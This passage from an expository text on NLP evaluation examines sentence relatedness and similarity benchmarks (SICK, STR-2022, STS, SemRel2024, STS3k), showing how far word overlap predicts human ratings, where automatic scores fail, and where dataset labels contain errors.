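SICK began with 1,500 pairs of captions, half describing photographs and half short video clips. The captions describe everyday scenes, so a program needs general knowledge (that a couple can be a bride and a groom) but no facts about particular people or events.

Marelli and colleagues first normalised the captions, removing or simplifying names, dates, numbers and multiword expressions. In the pair "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" and "The turtle followed the fish", the first caption stayed the same and the second became "The turtle is following the fish". They then wrote up to three new versions of each caption, which kept its meaning, reversed its meaning, or changed its meaning while reusing most of the words.

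| Version | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle is following the fish |
| Similar meaning | A sea turtle is hunting for food | The turtle is following the red fish |
| Opposite meaning | A sea turtle is not hunting for fish | The turtle isn't following the fish |
| Same words, different meaning | A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea | The fish is following the turtle |

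In the last step, Marelli and colleagues paired the two normalised captions with each other and each caption with all six rewritten sentences, which makes 13 pairs. They also added pairs of unrelated sentences drawn at random from different sources.

Word counting ranks the turtle sentences in the wrong order. Compared with "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", the sentence with *not* has a Dice score of 0.93, the one in which the fish hunts the turtle has 0.88, and the one with *food*, which is closest in meaning, has 0.86. In the second column, "The fish is following the turtle" has the same words as the original, so its Dice score is 1 and its mean vector is identical.

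Pairs that use the same words with a different meaning are very hard for mean vectors, but they make up only 7.1% of SICK, about 700 pairs, so the full set is easier. The two sentences are similar in meaning in 44.4% of the pairs, opposite or contrasting in 36.3%, and unrelated in 12.2%.

### How the ratings line up with the labels

Ten people recruited online judged each pair. Five saw the sentences in one order and five in the other, because the first sentence can influence how people read the second, and because entailment has to be checked in both directions. They rated relatedness from 1 to 5 and labelled the pair as an entailment, a contradiction (the second sentence must be false if the first is true) or neutral (the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true). The final rating is the average of the ten, and the final label is the majority choice.

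The table combines the counts that Marelli and colleagues give for the two halves of the data.

| Relatedness rating | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 2–3 | 0.1% | 8% | 22% |
| 3–4 | 5% | 70% | 49% |
| 4–5 | 95% | 22% | 12% |
| Number of pairs | 2,821 | 1,424 | 5,595 |

If one sentence entails the other, people almost always rate the two as closely related. A high relatedness rating is a much less reliable sign of entailment. Of the 3,672 pairs in the top relatedness band, 27% are not entailments, and 312 of these are contradictions.

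Contradictory sentences can be rated as highly related because sentences can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. In *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2017) report a rating of 4.2 for "There is no biker jumping in the air" and "A lone biker is jumping in the air". Sentences about a woman removing ingredients from a bowl and a woman adding ingredients to a bowl get 3.3. Sentences about an animal grazing and a policeman sitting on his bike get 1, although both could be true at once. The raters judged closeness of meaning broadly, and adding *not* to a sentence doesn't change its topic, actors or action.

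Yanaka and colleagues also tried a formula that uses only the correct entailment label, giving every entailing pair a 5 and every other pair a 3. Its scores correlate 0.653 with the human ratings on the test half of the data. The contest organisers' baseline, which only counts shared words, reaches 0.63, so counting shared words predicts relatedness on SICK about as well as knowing the correct entailment label.

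### The 2014 contest

SemEval is a series of contests in which research groups run their programs on the same language data. Twenty-one teams entered its 2014 SICK task, 17 of them in the relatedness part and 18 in the entailment part. They trained their programs on half of the data and were scored on the other half. The table shows results for the organisers' baselines and four of the teams.

| System | Relatedness (Pearson) | Entailment (accuracy) |
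|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | – | 56.7% |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 56.2% |
| CECL | 0.780 | 80.0% |
| Illinois-LH | 0.799 | 84.6% |
| UNAL-NLP | 0.804 | 83.1% |
| ECNU | 0.828 | 83.6% |

ECNU won the relatedness part and Illinois-LH won the entailment part. The top three official relatedness scores were 0.828, 0.827 and 0.827 (SemEval, 2014), so first place means very little. One of these three teams, The Meaning Factory, also submitted an unofficial run that used the order of the pairs in the data file as a clue. That run scored 0.842, higher than any official entry.

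Word overlap predicts relatedness well, but the organisers' version of it predicts entailment slightly less accurately than giving the same answer for every pair. This is what one would expect from the turtle sentences.

Thirteen of the 21 teams used some form of composition, computing a representation of a phrase or a whole sentence. Marelli and colleagues point out that the best systems were among them. But every system also used simpler features, which seem to account for much of their performance. ECNU's compositional feature reached 0.75 by itself. UNAL-NLP, which used no composition, came fourth in relatedness and third in entailment, helped somewhat by a feature for negation words.

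### Predicting ratings from the words that differ

Bestgen (2014) built the *CECL* entry alone to see how well a program could do without composition. Because so many pairs are small variations on the same sentence, Bestgen suspected that raters could also take a shortcut, ignoring what the two sentences share and judging only the difference.

To test this, Bestgen took pairs that differ in a single content word, such as "A man is singing to a girl" and "A man is singing to a woman". He computed an average rating for each swap from 3,500 training pairs. For example, the 16 pairs that swapped *man* and *woman* had an average rating of 3.6. He then used these averages to predict the ratings of 92 new pairs with the same swaps, ignoring the rest of each sentence. His predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual ratings.

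As Bestgen says, this doesn't prove that the raters failed to understand each sentence. They may have read every sentence properly and found that the rest of it made no difference. Either way, a program can predict these ratings without representing the sentence.

His first method, MeanMaxSim, compares words and never builds a sentence vector. For each word in one sentence it finds the most similar word in the other, and then it averages these best matches over both sentences:

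$$\text{MMS}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j) + \sum_j \max_i \cos(a_i, b_j)}{n + m}$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ and $b_1$ to $b_m$ are the vectors of the words in the two sentences, after very common words have been dropped. A word that occurs in both sentences matches itself and counts as 1. "The fish is hunting the turtle" would therefore get a perfect score against "The turtle is hunting the fish."

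Bestgen used LSA word vectors trained on three collections of 12 million, 100 million and 600 million words. MeanMaxSim scored about 0.70 with each, so the size of the collection made no difference. The cosine of mean LSA vectors scored 0.500, well below the 0.627 of his overlap baseline.

Averaging word vectors, the usual way to score sentences with them, does worse here than plain overlap. The vectors contain useful information, since MeanMaxSim beats plain overlap, but averaging probably blurs exact matches, which are the best clue in SICK. If two sentences share four words out of five, MeanMaxSim counts the four as full matches. In an average, the fifth word shifts the whole vector, and can shift it a lot if its own vector is long.

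The second method, Bestgen's contest entry, learns from the training pairs. It lists the words that occur more often in one sentence than in the other, compresses these lists into 140 dimensions, and fits a regression to the ratings with MeanMaxSim as an additional predictor. It reached 0.780 and came sixth of 17. A version for entailment was 80.0% accurate and also came sixth.

The entailment score is surprisingly high for a method that can't represent the direction of entailment. The lists record how much a word's counts differ between the two sentences but not which sentence uses it more, and MeanMaxSim is symmetric, so the program must give the same answer for "A entails B" as for "B entails A". It was still right on four pairs out of five, 4.6 points behind the winner.

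### Negation words and overlap in the winning system

The winner on entailment had many more features, and Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, report how it performed with only some of them. One feature records whether either sentence contains *not*, *no* or *nobody*. Another is the share of words the sentences have in common. The program also aligns the two sentences word by word and compares the chunks left over.

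It uses two kinds of similarity for the comparison. Distributional similarity is based on which words occur together in the captions of 31,783 photographs, each with five captions. What Lai and Hockenmaier call denotational similarity treats the meaning of a phrase as the set of photographs it describes, so two phrases are similar if they tend to describe the same photographs. For instance, *sit* and *eat lunch* are similar by this measure because people eating lunch are usually sitting.

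The table shows results on a small set of trial pairs. The first three columns give the percentage of pairs with each label that the program got right.

| Features | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | All pairs | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 85.4 | 0.0 | 86.4 | 61.0 | 0.093 |
| Word overlap | 82.9 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.694 |
| Overlap and a sentence vector | 84.7 | 64.5 | 0.0 | 66.4 | 0.697 |
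| Overlap and antonyms | 83.6 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 0.704 |
| Overlap and both similarities | 85.4 | 68.7 | 60.8 | 77.0 | 0.782 |
| All features | 86.5 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 84.2 | 0.802 |

Checking for a negation word finds 86.4% of the contradictions, more than the full system does, without identifying what the word negates or whether the sentences are about the same event. This works because the Trento group repeatedly reversed the meaning of captions by adding *not*, the simplest way to do it. The same feature is almost useless for predicting relatedness (0.093), since people rate contradictions near the middle of the scale.

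To Lai and Hockenmaier's surprise, the antonym feature did not help with contradictions but raised accuracy on entailments from 63.8% to 82.6%. They built their list of "antonyms" from the training labels. It contains word pairs, like *boy* and *girl* or *cat* and *dog*, that appeared in neutral or contradictory sentence pairs but never in entailing ones. In SICK, if two sentences share most of their words and the remaining words aren't on the list, one sentence probably entails the other.

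Marelli and colleagues accept the criticism and call this way of detecting entailment "very brittle". They add that it would have failed if they had sometimes combined negation with rearranged words. For example, "The fish isn't following the turtle" contains a negation word and shares nearly all its words with "The turtle is following the fish", but the two don't contradict each other.

Tricks explain only part of the 84.6% accuracy. Without the negation feature, the two similarity measures raise accuracy from 65% to 77% and find most of the contradictions. But they measure which words and phrases go together, which is still association, though a more refined kind. The one feature that represents the meaning of the whole sentence, a vector made by multiplying the word vectors element by element, adds 1.4 points to the accuracy and 0.003 to the relatedness correlation.

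### What a high score on SICK proves

Suppose a model matches the human ratings perfectly except on the 7.1% of pairs with the same words and a different meaning, and gives each of those the maximum of 5, as if they were perfect paraphrases. In one such pair, two children make snow angels in one sentence and two angels make snow on the children in the other, and people rated it 2.9. If we take 2.9 as typical and estimate the spread of all the ratings from the table above, the model's correlation is about 0.85, which is higher than the contest winner's.

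No real system is perfect on the other 93%, so we can't tell from the score whether the contestants ignored word order. A gain of 0.02 on SICK could come from better handling of who did what to whom or, just as easily, of synonyms.

The 36.3% of pairs with opposite meanings don't make up for this, although many of them also combine shared words with a changed meaning. A method can often identify them from a single word when judging entailment. People rate most of them fairly high for relatedness anyway, so a method based on word overlap is not far wrong there.

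After the contest, Bentivogli, Bernardi and colleagues found in *SICK through the SemEval glasses* that many of the systems were quite sensitive to the proportions of the different types of pair. Many also got worse when the sentences had extra complexity that made no difference to people. The more compositional systems seemed to cope better with changed proportions, though the researchers wanted further evidence for this. A single correlation over a fixed mix of pairs would hide such an advantage.

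Even programs that reason explicitly get much of their relatedness score from overlap. Yanaka and colleagues translated each sentence into a logical formula, had a theorem prover try to derive one from the other, and used details of the proof as features. The most useful feature was the share of predicates that the two formulas have in common, which scored 0.691 alone. The feature recording whether the prover had found an entailment or a contradiction scored only 0.386. All the logical features together reached 0.798, and a set of ordinary features, such as shared nouns and verbs and LSA, reached 0.793. Combining the two sets gave 0.838, which is good evidence that they contain different information. A neural network had already reached 0.882.

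The logic did help where it should. For the woman removing or adding ingredients, the ordinary features predicted a rating of 4.1 and the logical ones 3.5, against an actual 3.3. But the logic could also produce large errors, as with a pair in which a woman puts a baby into a trash can and a person puts meat into a skillet. The program filled the gaps in its proof with rules that turned *baby* into *meat* and *trash* into *skillet*, and predicted 3.3 where people had given a rating of 1.0.

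SICK's sentences are also rewrites of one another, so they share far more words than sentences usually do. Abdalla and colleagues later measured how well word overlap predicts relatedness in more varied text.

### Errors in the labels

Some of SICK's entailment labels are inconsistent. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but the raters judged each direction separately. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017), in *Textual Inference*, found 611 pairs whose two labels can't both be right. In 8 of them, A is labeled as entailing B while B is labeled as contradicting A. In the other 603, one direction is labeled a contradiction and the other neutral.

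They looked closely at 108 of these. In 81, the problem was that the raters hadn't been told whether the two sentences were about the same people. In one pair, the first sentence describes an Asian woman in a crowd carrying a black bag, and the second describes one not carrying a black bag. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same woman, but both can be true if they describe different women. The raters also didn't know that the sentences had been captions.

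Other cases depend on how the raters understood a word. They decided that cracking an egg into a bowl entails cracking it into a dish, but also that cracking it into a dish contradicts cracking it into a bowl. They presumably took "dish" to mean any container in the first judgment and something flat in the second. The researchers then checked all 1,513 pairs with one-way entailment and judged 178 of them, almost 12%, to be wrong.

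Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) spent two years reviewing the whole collection for *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*. They first ran five logic-based programs on all the pairs. They kept the original label where the programs confirmed it and labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand. Each of these could get two labels, one for strict logic and one for common sense. For example, people on a beach are probably near the sea, but lakes have beaches too, so a pair that relies on this inference is neutral in strict logic but an entailment by common sense.

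About 9% of the labels changed. The largest change, under strict logic, was that 699 neutral pairs became contradictions. In one pair, four people are walking on the beach in the first sentence and sitting on the beach in the second. Not all of the original labels were mistakes in the ordinary sense, because the new labels treat the two sentences as being about the same event wherever possible, and the original raters had no such rule. The change matters for the negation trick because pairs like the beach example are now contradictions with no negation word.

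The 2023 project also tested what models learn from such labels. RoBERTa, a contextual model, was 90.5% accurate on the test half after training on the original labels. On the 575 test pairs whose label had changed under strict logic, it gave the corrected label only 19.5% of the time. The published figures imply that it gave the original label on about three quarters of them. Some of a model's measured success on SICK therefore comes from agreeing with labels that experts reject. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on the corrected labels instead, its accuracy on the 575 pairs rose to 57.2%.

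### Pairs that differ in one respect

SICK was built by systematic rewriting, so many pairs differ in only one way and can be sorted by that difference. Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, picked out 877 such pairs and compared the human ratings with several automatic scores. The table shows two of these, BLEU and BERTScore. BLEU counts the word sequences that two sentences share. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other sentence, much as MeanMaxSim does, but uses vectors from a contextual model. All the scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

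| Difference between the sentences | Pairs | People | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | 78 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Near-synonym | 26 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Broader or narrower word | 116 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Modifier left out | 155 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Related kinds (*dog*, *cat*) | 35 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Opposite word | 157 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Roles switched | 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
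| Negation | 156 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

BERTScore gives a sentence pair with opposite words about the same score as a pair with a broader and a narrower word, while people rate the two pairs very differently. The big-horse error from the Johns Hopkins study also occurs here, with contextual vectors.

The contrast is even clearer between passive pairs and pairs with switched roles. People rate a sentence and its passive form, which has the same meaning, as nearly identical, but they give much lower ratings when the roles are switched and the sentences differ in who does what. Both automatic scores are higher for the switched roles than for the passives. This is direct evidence that the scores depend more on the wording than on the event, which no overall correlation on SICK could have shown.

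The ratings also depend on whether people are asked about similarity or relatedness. Zeidler and colleagues sorted some pairs from another collection, whose raters had judged similarity. Sentences in that collection that differ by a pair like *dog* and *cat* averaged 0.28, against 0.63 in SICK. The comparison is rough, since it uses different sentences and only 20 and 35 pairs, but it fits the generous ratings that SICK's raters gave to contradictions.

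The sample has 156 pairs that differ by a negation and 157 that differ by an opposite word, but only eight in which two participants swap roles. That is too few for a firm estimate of how badly a method handles roles. A set built around such reversals, like the later STS3k, is much better for measuring this.

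## STR-2022: how far shared words alone predict relatedness

STR-2022 (for "semantic textual relatedness") has 5,500 pairs of English sentences, each with a relatedness score from 0 to 1. Abdalla and colleagues took the sentences from seven sources, so the collection shows better than SICK how well shared words predict relatedness in ordinary text. Counting shared words predicts the scores almost as well as averaging word2vec vectors does.

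### Choosing and judging the pairs

The sentence pairs in STR-2022 come from book reviews, tweets, photo captions, Wikipedia, Yahoo Answers posts, machine-made paraphrases, and an older dataset of similarity ratings. In 1,250 of the pairs, one sentence is supposedly a paraphrase of the other.

Two randomly chosen sentences are usually unrelated, so Abdalla and colleagues looked for pairs with varying amounts of word overlap. Two Wikipedia sentences had to share between 25% and 75% of their words. For the book reviews, the researchers took many more pairs with high overlap than with low overlap. Before comparing captions, they replaced each word with its most common synonym, so that synonyms counted as shared words. They paired tweets by subject (Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or abortion) instead of by overlap, with 500 pairs on the same side and 250 on opposite sides.

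Raters judged the sentence pairs by best-worst scaling, as in the Johns Hopkins study, but saw four pairs at a time, so each judgement settled five of the six possible comparisons. Each pair appeared in about eight sets, and 389 people made nearly 22,000 judgements. The instructions gave examples and a little advice but no technical definition of relatedness. Even so, the raters agreed well, with a split-half reliability of 0.84.

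Two sentence pairs with the same Dice score can be at opposite ends of the relatedness scale. "It is sometimes referred to as the trunk" and "Some people also call it the trunk" have a Dice score of 0.40 and a relatedness score of 0.97. "A person is riding a horse" and "A woman is slicing potatoes" also have a Dice score of 0.40, because both contain *a* and *is*, but their relatedness score is 0.06.

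### Overlap against word vectors

The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores. GloVe and fastText produce static vectors, as word2vec does. GloVe fits its vectors to counts of which words occur together, and fastText uses parts of words as well as whole words. BERT is a contextual model from Google, and RoBERTa is a version of it with more training.

| Method | Correlation with people |
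|---|---|
| Shared words (Dice) | 0.57 |
| fastText, mean vector | 0.29 |
| GloVe, mean vector | 0.49 |
| word2vec, mean vector | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, untuned | 0.48 |
| BERT, untuned | 0.58 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.83 |

Most of the static vectors do worse than counting shared words, and so does untuned RoBERTa. The scores also depend on how the word vectors are combined. When Abdalla and colleagues kept the largest value in each dimension instead of the mean, GloVe rose to 0.56 and word2vec fell to 0.54, both just below Dice.

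Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task. Here, the model trains on four fifths of the STR-2022 scores, which moves the cosine for each pair towards the human score, and is tested on the remaining fifth. BERT's rise from 0.58 to 0.82 suggests that the untuned cosine was a bad measure of what the model had learned, as Diera and Scherp's probes suggested for opposites. But the extra training could also have taught it the raters' habits, whatever their basis. Abdalla and colleagues leave the question of whether logic or common-sense reasoning affects relatedness to later work.

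### Where overlap fails

A scatter plot of overlap against relatedness shows the pattern behind the 0.57 correlation. Some pairs lie along the diagonal, where more shared words go with higher relatedness. Many others share few words but have high relatedness scores, so low overlap is only weak evidence that two sentences are unrelated. Almost no pairs combine high overlap with low relatedness, which makes high overlap good evidence that two sentences are related.

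Pairs that reverse who does what to whom might not supply the missing cases of high word overlap and low relatedness. Raters tend to treat such pairs as fairly close, as they did in SICK, even though the two sentences describe different events.

Word overlap also predicts relatedness much better in the upper half of the scale. Its correlation is 0.52 among pairs with a relatedness score of at least 0.5, but only 0.14 among the rest. For word2vec, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.14. Splitting the scale in half lowers correlations, but this doesn't explain why the drop is so much larger in the lower half. The best predictor there was related proper nouns, at 0.34, presumably because two loosely connected sentences seem closer when both mention the same person or place.

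Abdalla and colleagues then recomputed the word2vec scores using only some of the words. Nouns, names and pronouns alone reached 0.60, compared with 0.61 for all the words (both computed over the whole collection at once). Verbs and auxiliaries reached 0.32. On the roughly 1,600 pairs where a program could find the grammatical subjects and objects, related objects mattered more than related subjects (0.43 compared with 0.29).

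These results suggest that the scores depend mainly on what the two sentences are about. Entailment often depends on verbs and small words instead. For example, "Bob was murdered" entails that Bob is dead but "Bob was married" doesn't, and adding *not* can reverse the meaning of either sentence. However, some of the difference between nouns and verbs may come from word2vec. If its verb vectors are worse than its noun vectors, verbs will predict relatedness badly even if readers pay close attention to them.

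### Seven sources, seven baselines

Results differ widely across the seven sources covered by the 0.57 figure. The last column of the table gives results for a version of RoBERTa that had no training examples from the source being tested.

| Source | Dice | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Same, without this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (formal and informal) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Older similarity ratings | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
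| Photo captions | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Book reviews | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Machine paraphrases | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Tweets | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning carries over well from one kind of text to another, so the model isn't just learning quirks of each source. Tweets are the exception. Every pair of tweets has the same subject, so topic can't separate the more related pairs from the less related ones, and both methods lose much of their accuracy. The tweets are the nearest STR-2022 comes to holding association constant. But Abdalla and colleagues don't report reliability for each source, and raters agreeing less about tweets may also explain the drop.

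The Yahoo pairs combine 300 paraphrases, each a formal and an informal version of one sentence, with 700 pairs of separate sentences. The overlap baseline may do well there partly because this selection lets it tell the two groups apart. The Wikipedia pairs also mix two kinds, but the sentences in every pair had to share between 25% and 75% of their words, so counting shared words can't separate the kinds as easily.

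Selection matters more generally because a correlation depends on how widely the predictor varies. Suppose relatedness rises with overlap along a straight line of slope $b$, with scatter $\sigma_e$ around the line, and let $\sigma_x$ be the spread of the overlap scores. Then

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The correlation of 0.57 between word overlap and relatedness would fall to 0.33 for new pairs with half the spread in overlap, even with the same language and raters. With twice the spread, it would rise to 0.81. Abdalla and colleagues chose most of their pairs for varied overlap, so 0.57 describes this collection rather than English in general.

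### Does word2vec add anything to overlap?

Two predictors with nearly equal correlations may contain the same information or different information. On SICK, Yanaka and colleagues got a clear gain by combining logical and ordinary features that scored about the same alone. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.57 on STR-2022 don't show whether combining word2vec and Dice would give a similar gain.

Word overlap and the cosine between averaged word vectors should agree, because each shared word adds the same vector to both averages and so tends to pull them together. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found a moderate to strong correlation between overlap and cosine in experiments on English and Portuguese sentences with idioms, for both static and contextual models.

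The usual tool for this question is the partial correlation, which measures how well two things agree after removing what a third predicts about each. Let $h$ be the human scores, $v$ the word2vec scores and $d$ the Dice scores. The partial correlation of $h$ and $v$, with $d$ held constant, is

$$r_{hv \cdot d} = \frac{r_{hv} - r_{hd}\,r_{vd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hd}^2)(1 - r_{vd}^2)}}$$

Applied to ranks, it works for Spearman correlations too. Abdalla and colleagues don't report $r_{vd}$, the correlation between word2vec and Dice, so the 0.8 used here is only an illustration:

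$$r_{hv \cdot d} = \frac{0.60 - 0.57 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.57^2)(1 - 0.8^2)}} = \frac{0.144}{0.493} \approx 0.29$$

On this assumption, word2vec accounts for about 8.5% (0.29 squared) of the variation in human scores that overlap does not explain. The best weighted combination of word2vec and overlap would correlate with human scores at about 0.62, hardly better than word2vec alone.

If word2vec similarity and Dice overlap had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.44. Whatever their true correlation is, the partial correlation can't fall below about 0.23, because overlap alone reaches only 0.57, and the best combination of the two must do at least as well as word2vec alone, which reaches 0.60. So word2vec does add something to Dice on this collection, although probably not much.

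Even a large partial correlation would not settle the question about meaning, because holding Dice constant removes the effect of repeated words but not of related ones. The gain may still come from lexical association.

The same limit applies to *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared the pattern of relationships between psychological scales in 14 models with the pattern in people. To check whether the models were simply responding to similar wording in the questions, the researchers partialled out that similarity, which lowered the agreement by less than 0.01 on average. They warn that this doesn't rule out broader associations that the models had learned.

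### The STS benchmark measures equivalence

The more widely used collection is the STS benchmark (for "semantic textual similarity"). Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) assembled it in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* from contests held between 2012 and 2017. It has 8,628 English sentence pairs from news, captions and online forums, which raters scored from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). The instructions illustrate a 5 with two sentences about a bird taking a bath in a sink, which use different words for the bird, the bathing and the sink. A pair that shares only a topic, such as one sentence about a woman playing the violin and another about a young lady enjoying guitar music, gets a 1.

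This scale comes closer to entailment than a relatedness scale does, since two equivalent sentences entail each other, but it doesn't record the direction of entailment. Its example of a 4 pairs "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" with "Two boys are playing a video game". The first sentence entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first, and the pair would get the same score in either order.

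Sentences can also be closely related when their meanings are quite different, as in the *SemRel2024* example of "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon". Researchers disagree on whether entailment counts as similarity. Abdalla and colleagues count entailing sentences as similar, while *SemRel2024* and the contest based on it, *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), list entailment as a kind of relatedness outside similarity.

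STR-2022 includes 250 sentence pairs from the similarity contests, 50 from each one-point band of similarity scores. To compare the two scales, Abdalla and colleagues checked whether relatedness and similarity scores ranked the pairs within each band in the same order. The Spearman correlation was only 0.25 for pairs with similarity scores between 1 and 2, and 0.19 between 3 and 4. It was about 0.49 between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 5.

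The two scales probably do rank sentences quite differently, as the researchers conclude, but this test exaggerates the difference. Within a band one point wide, much of the order comes from noise in the ratings, and with 50 pairs a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. A correlation over all 250 pairs would better measure how far the scales agree overall.

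Word overlap also predicts similarity well. The baseline in the 2017 contest represented each sentence as a list of 0s and 1s marking which words it contains, then took the cosine of the two lists. This equals Dice when the sentences are the same length. On that year's 250 English pairs, the baseline reached a Pearson correlation of 0.728, and the winner reached 0.855. Across the main tracks, which also covered Arabic and Spanish, the baseline would have ranked 23rd among 44 systems.

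Cer and colleagues chose the 2017 sentence pairs by the cosine of summed word vectors, so a distributional model partly determined the test's contents. They also re-paired sentences from a collection with entailment labels so that those labels would not reveal the similarity scores.

On the full benchmark's test set, mean word2vec vectors scored 0.565 and mean GloVe vectors 0.406, while the best contest entry scored 0.810. The word-counting score of 0.728 was measured on different sentence pairs, so it doesn't show that counting beats word2vec.

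The leading systems made the familiar error of scoring pairs too high when the sentences shared most of their words but differed in meaning. People gave 1.8 to a pair describing a man carrying a canoe with a dog and a dog carrying a man in a canoe, while five top systems gave it between 3.2 and 5.0. Four of those systems also gave 4.0 or more to a pair describing a girl swimming with goggles and a girl swimming without them, which people scored at 3.0.

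### Overlap in thirteen languages

*SemRel2024* extends the STR-2022 method to 13 languages, mostly from Africa and Asia, with native speakers as raters. Split-half reliability ranges from 0.64 for Algerian Arabic to 0.96 for the Marathi and Telugu test sets. The overlap baseline varies more, from 0.31 for Hausa to 0.71 for Afrikaans. It is 0.67 on the new English test set.

Two multilingual contextual models did badly without fine-tuning. Multilingual BERT beat word overlap in only five of the 13 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa did so only in Spanish. In Amharic, multilingual BERT scored 0.13 and overlap scored 0.63. After fine-tuning on the nine languages with training data, LaBSE, a sentence encoder covering 109 languages, beat overlap in all nine, though only by 0.70 to 0.67 in Spanish.

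The researchers paired sentences differently across languages, depending on the text they could find, so the baselines are hard to compare. For Afrikaans, they combined random pairs with pairs sharing at least five words, two groups that a word-overlap measure can tell apart. But selecting pairs by overlap doesn't guarantee a high baseline. It was the only method used for Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Indonesian and Moroccan Arabic, where the baselines are 0.31, 0.33, 0.55 and 0.63. Differences in grammar and spelling may also affect the baselines, since Dice counts two forms of a word as different words.

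In one Indonesian pair, each sentence says that a village has four schools, and only the name of the village differs. People rated the pair's relatedness at 0.83, although neither sentence gives any information about the other village.

### Current models on these benchmarks

By 2020, fine-tuned models had little room left to improve on the STS benchmark. Chandrasekaran and Mago (2020), in *Comparative analysis of word embeddings in assessing semantic similarity of complex sentences*, cite a Pearson correlation of 0.925 for the best of these models. They built 50 sentence pairs from definitions of computing terms, which are harder to read than the benchmark's captions and headlines, and the correlations of the models they tested fell by 10 to 20% on these pairs.

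Today's embedding models turn a whole text into one vector and usually need no fine-tuning on the benchmark. *TextME* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.919 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B on the STS benchmark. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models prompted to rate each pair. On subsets of ten similarity and relatedness datasets, including SICK, the best embedding model averaged 0.888 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.885.

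These models match the average rating better than individual people do. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, had two annotators re-rate samples of 30 to 50 pairs from each of four English datasets. The annotators' ratings correlated 0.831 with the original scores, and the best model's correlated 0.885. Averaging removes individual raters' noise from the original scores, so a model can beat a single rater without understanding the sentences better. High scores also leave little room to tell good models apart. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2026), a survey, makes this point about the STS benchmark.

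In Arabic, the same experiment gave the opposite result, with the single annotator scoring 0.675 and the best model 0.409. Newer models aren't always better outside English either. On the STS benchmark translated into ten Indian languages, the older IndicSBERT averaged 0.843, against 0.751 for the best embedding model derived from a large language model, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity* (2026).

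The gap is wider for African languages. Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025), in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, tested embedding models on the SemRel data for seven of them. Google's Gemini Embedding had the highest average, 0.650, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, among the strongest models in English, scored 0.547. SemRel has seven African languages, counting the three varieties of Arabic separately, and their word-overlap baselines average 0.48.

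## STS3k: sentences with the same words in different roles

Only eight of the SICK pairs that Zeidler and colleagues sorted differ in who does what to whom. *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2025) introduces STS3k, a collection of 2,800 pairs of English sentences, more than 900 of which have mostly the same words in different roles. In 1,735 of the 2,800 pairs, which the researchers call adversarial, word overlap is a misleading guide to similarity in meaning. On these pairs, similarity scores from averaged word vectors correlate negatively with human ratings.

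### Writing pairs in which overlap misleads

Fodor and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand because they found the older collections messy. In a sample of 50 forum sentences from the STS benchmark, for example, 13 were fragments or contained a pronoun that referred to nothing in the sentence. Every STS3k sentence has a single clause with a subject, a verb and a direct object, and some also have elements such as an adjective, a time or a place. The researchers excluded proper names, pronouns, conjunctions and explicit negation.

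In the 1,065 ordinary pairs, the two sentences share some elements and differ in others. For example, "Malaria infects millions of people each year" and "Malaria occurs mostly in tropical countries" share only a subject. The adversarial pairs come in six types.

| Type | Pairs | How the sentences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Double swap | 538 | Two of the subject, verb and object trade places |
| Triple swap | 197 | Subject, verb and object all trade places |
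| Quadruple swap | 179 | The indirect object moves too |
| Added modifiers | 679 | One sentence has one to six extra details |
| Paraphrase | 71 | Similar meaning, few or no shared words |
| Implicit negative | 71 | Opposite situations, without a word like *not* |

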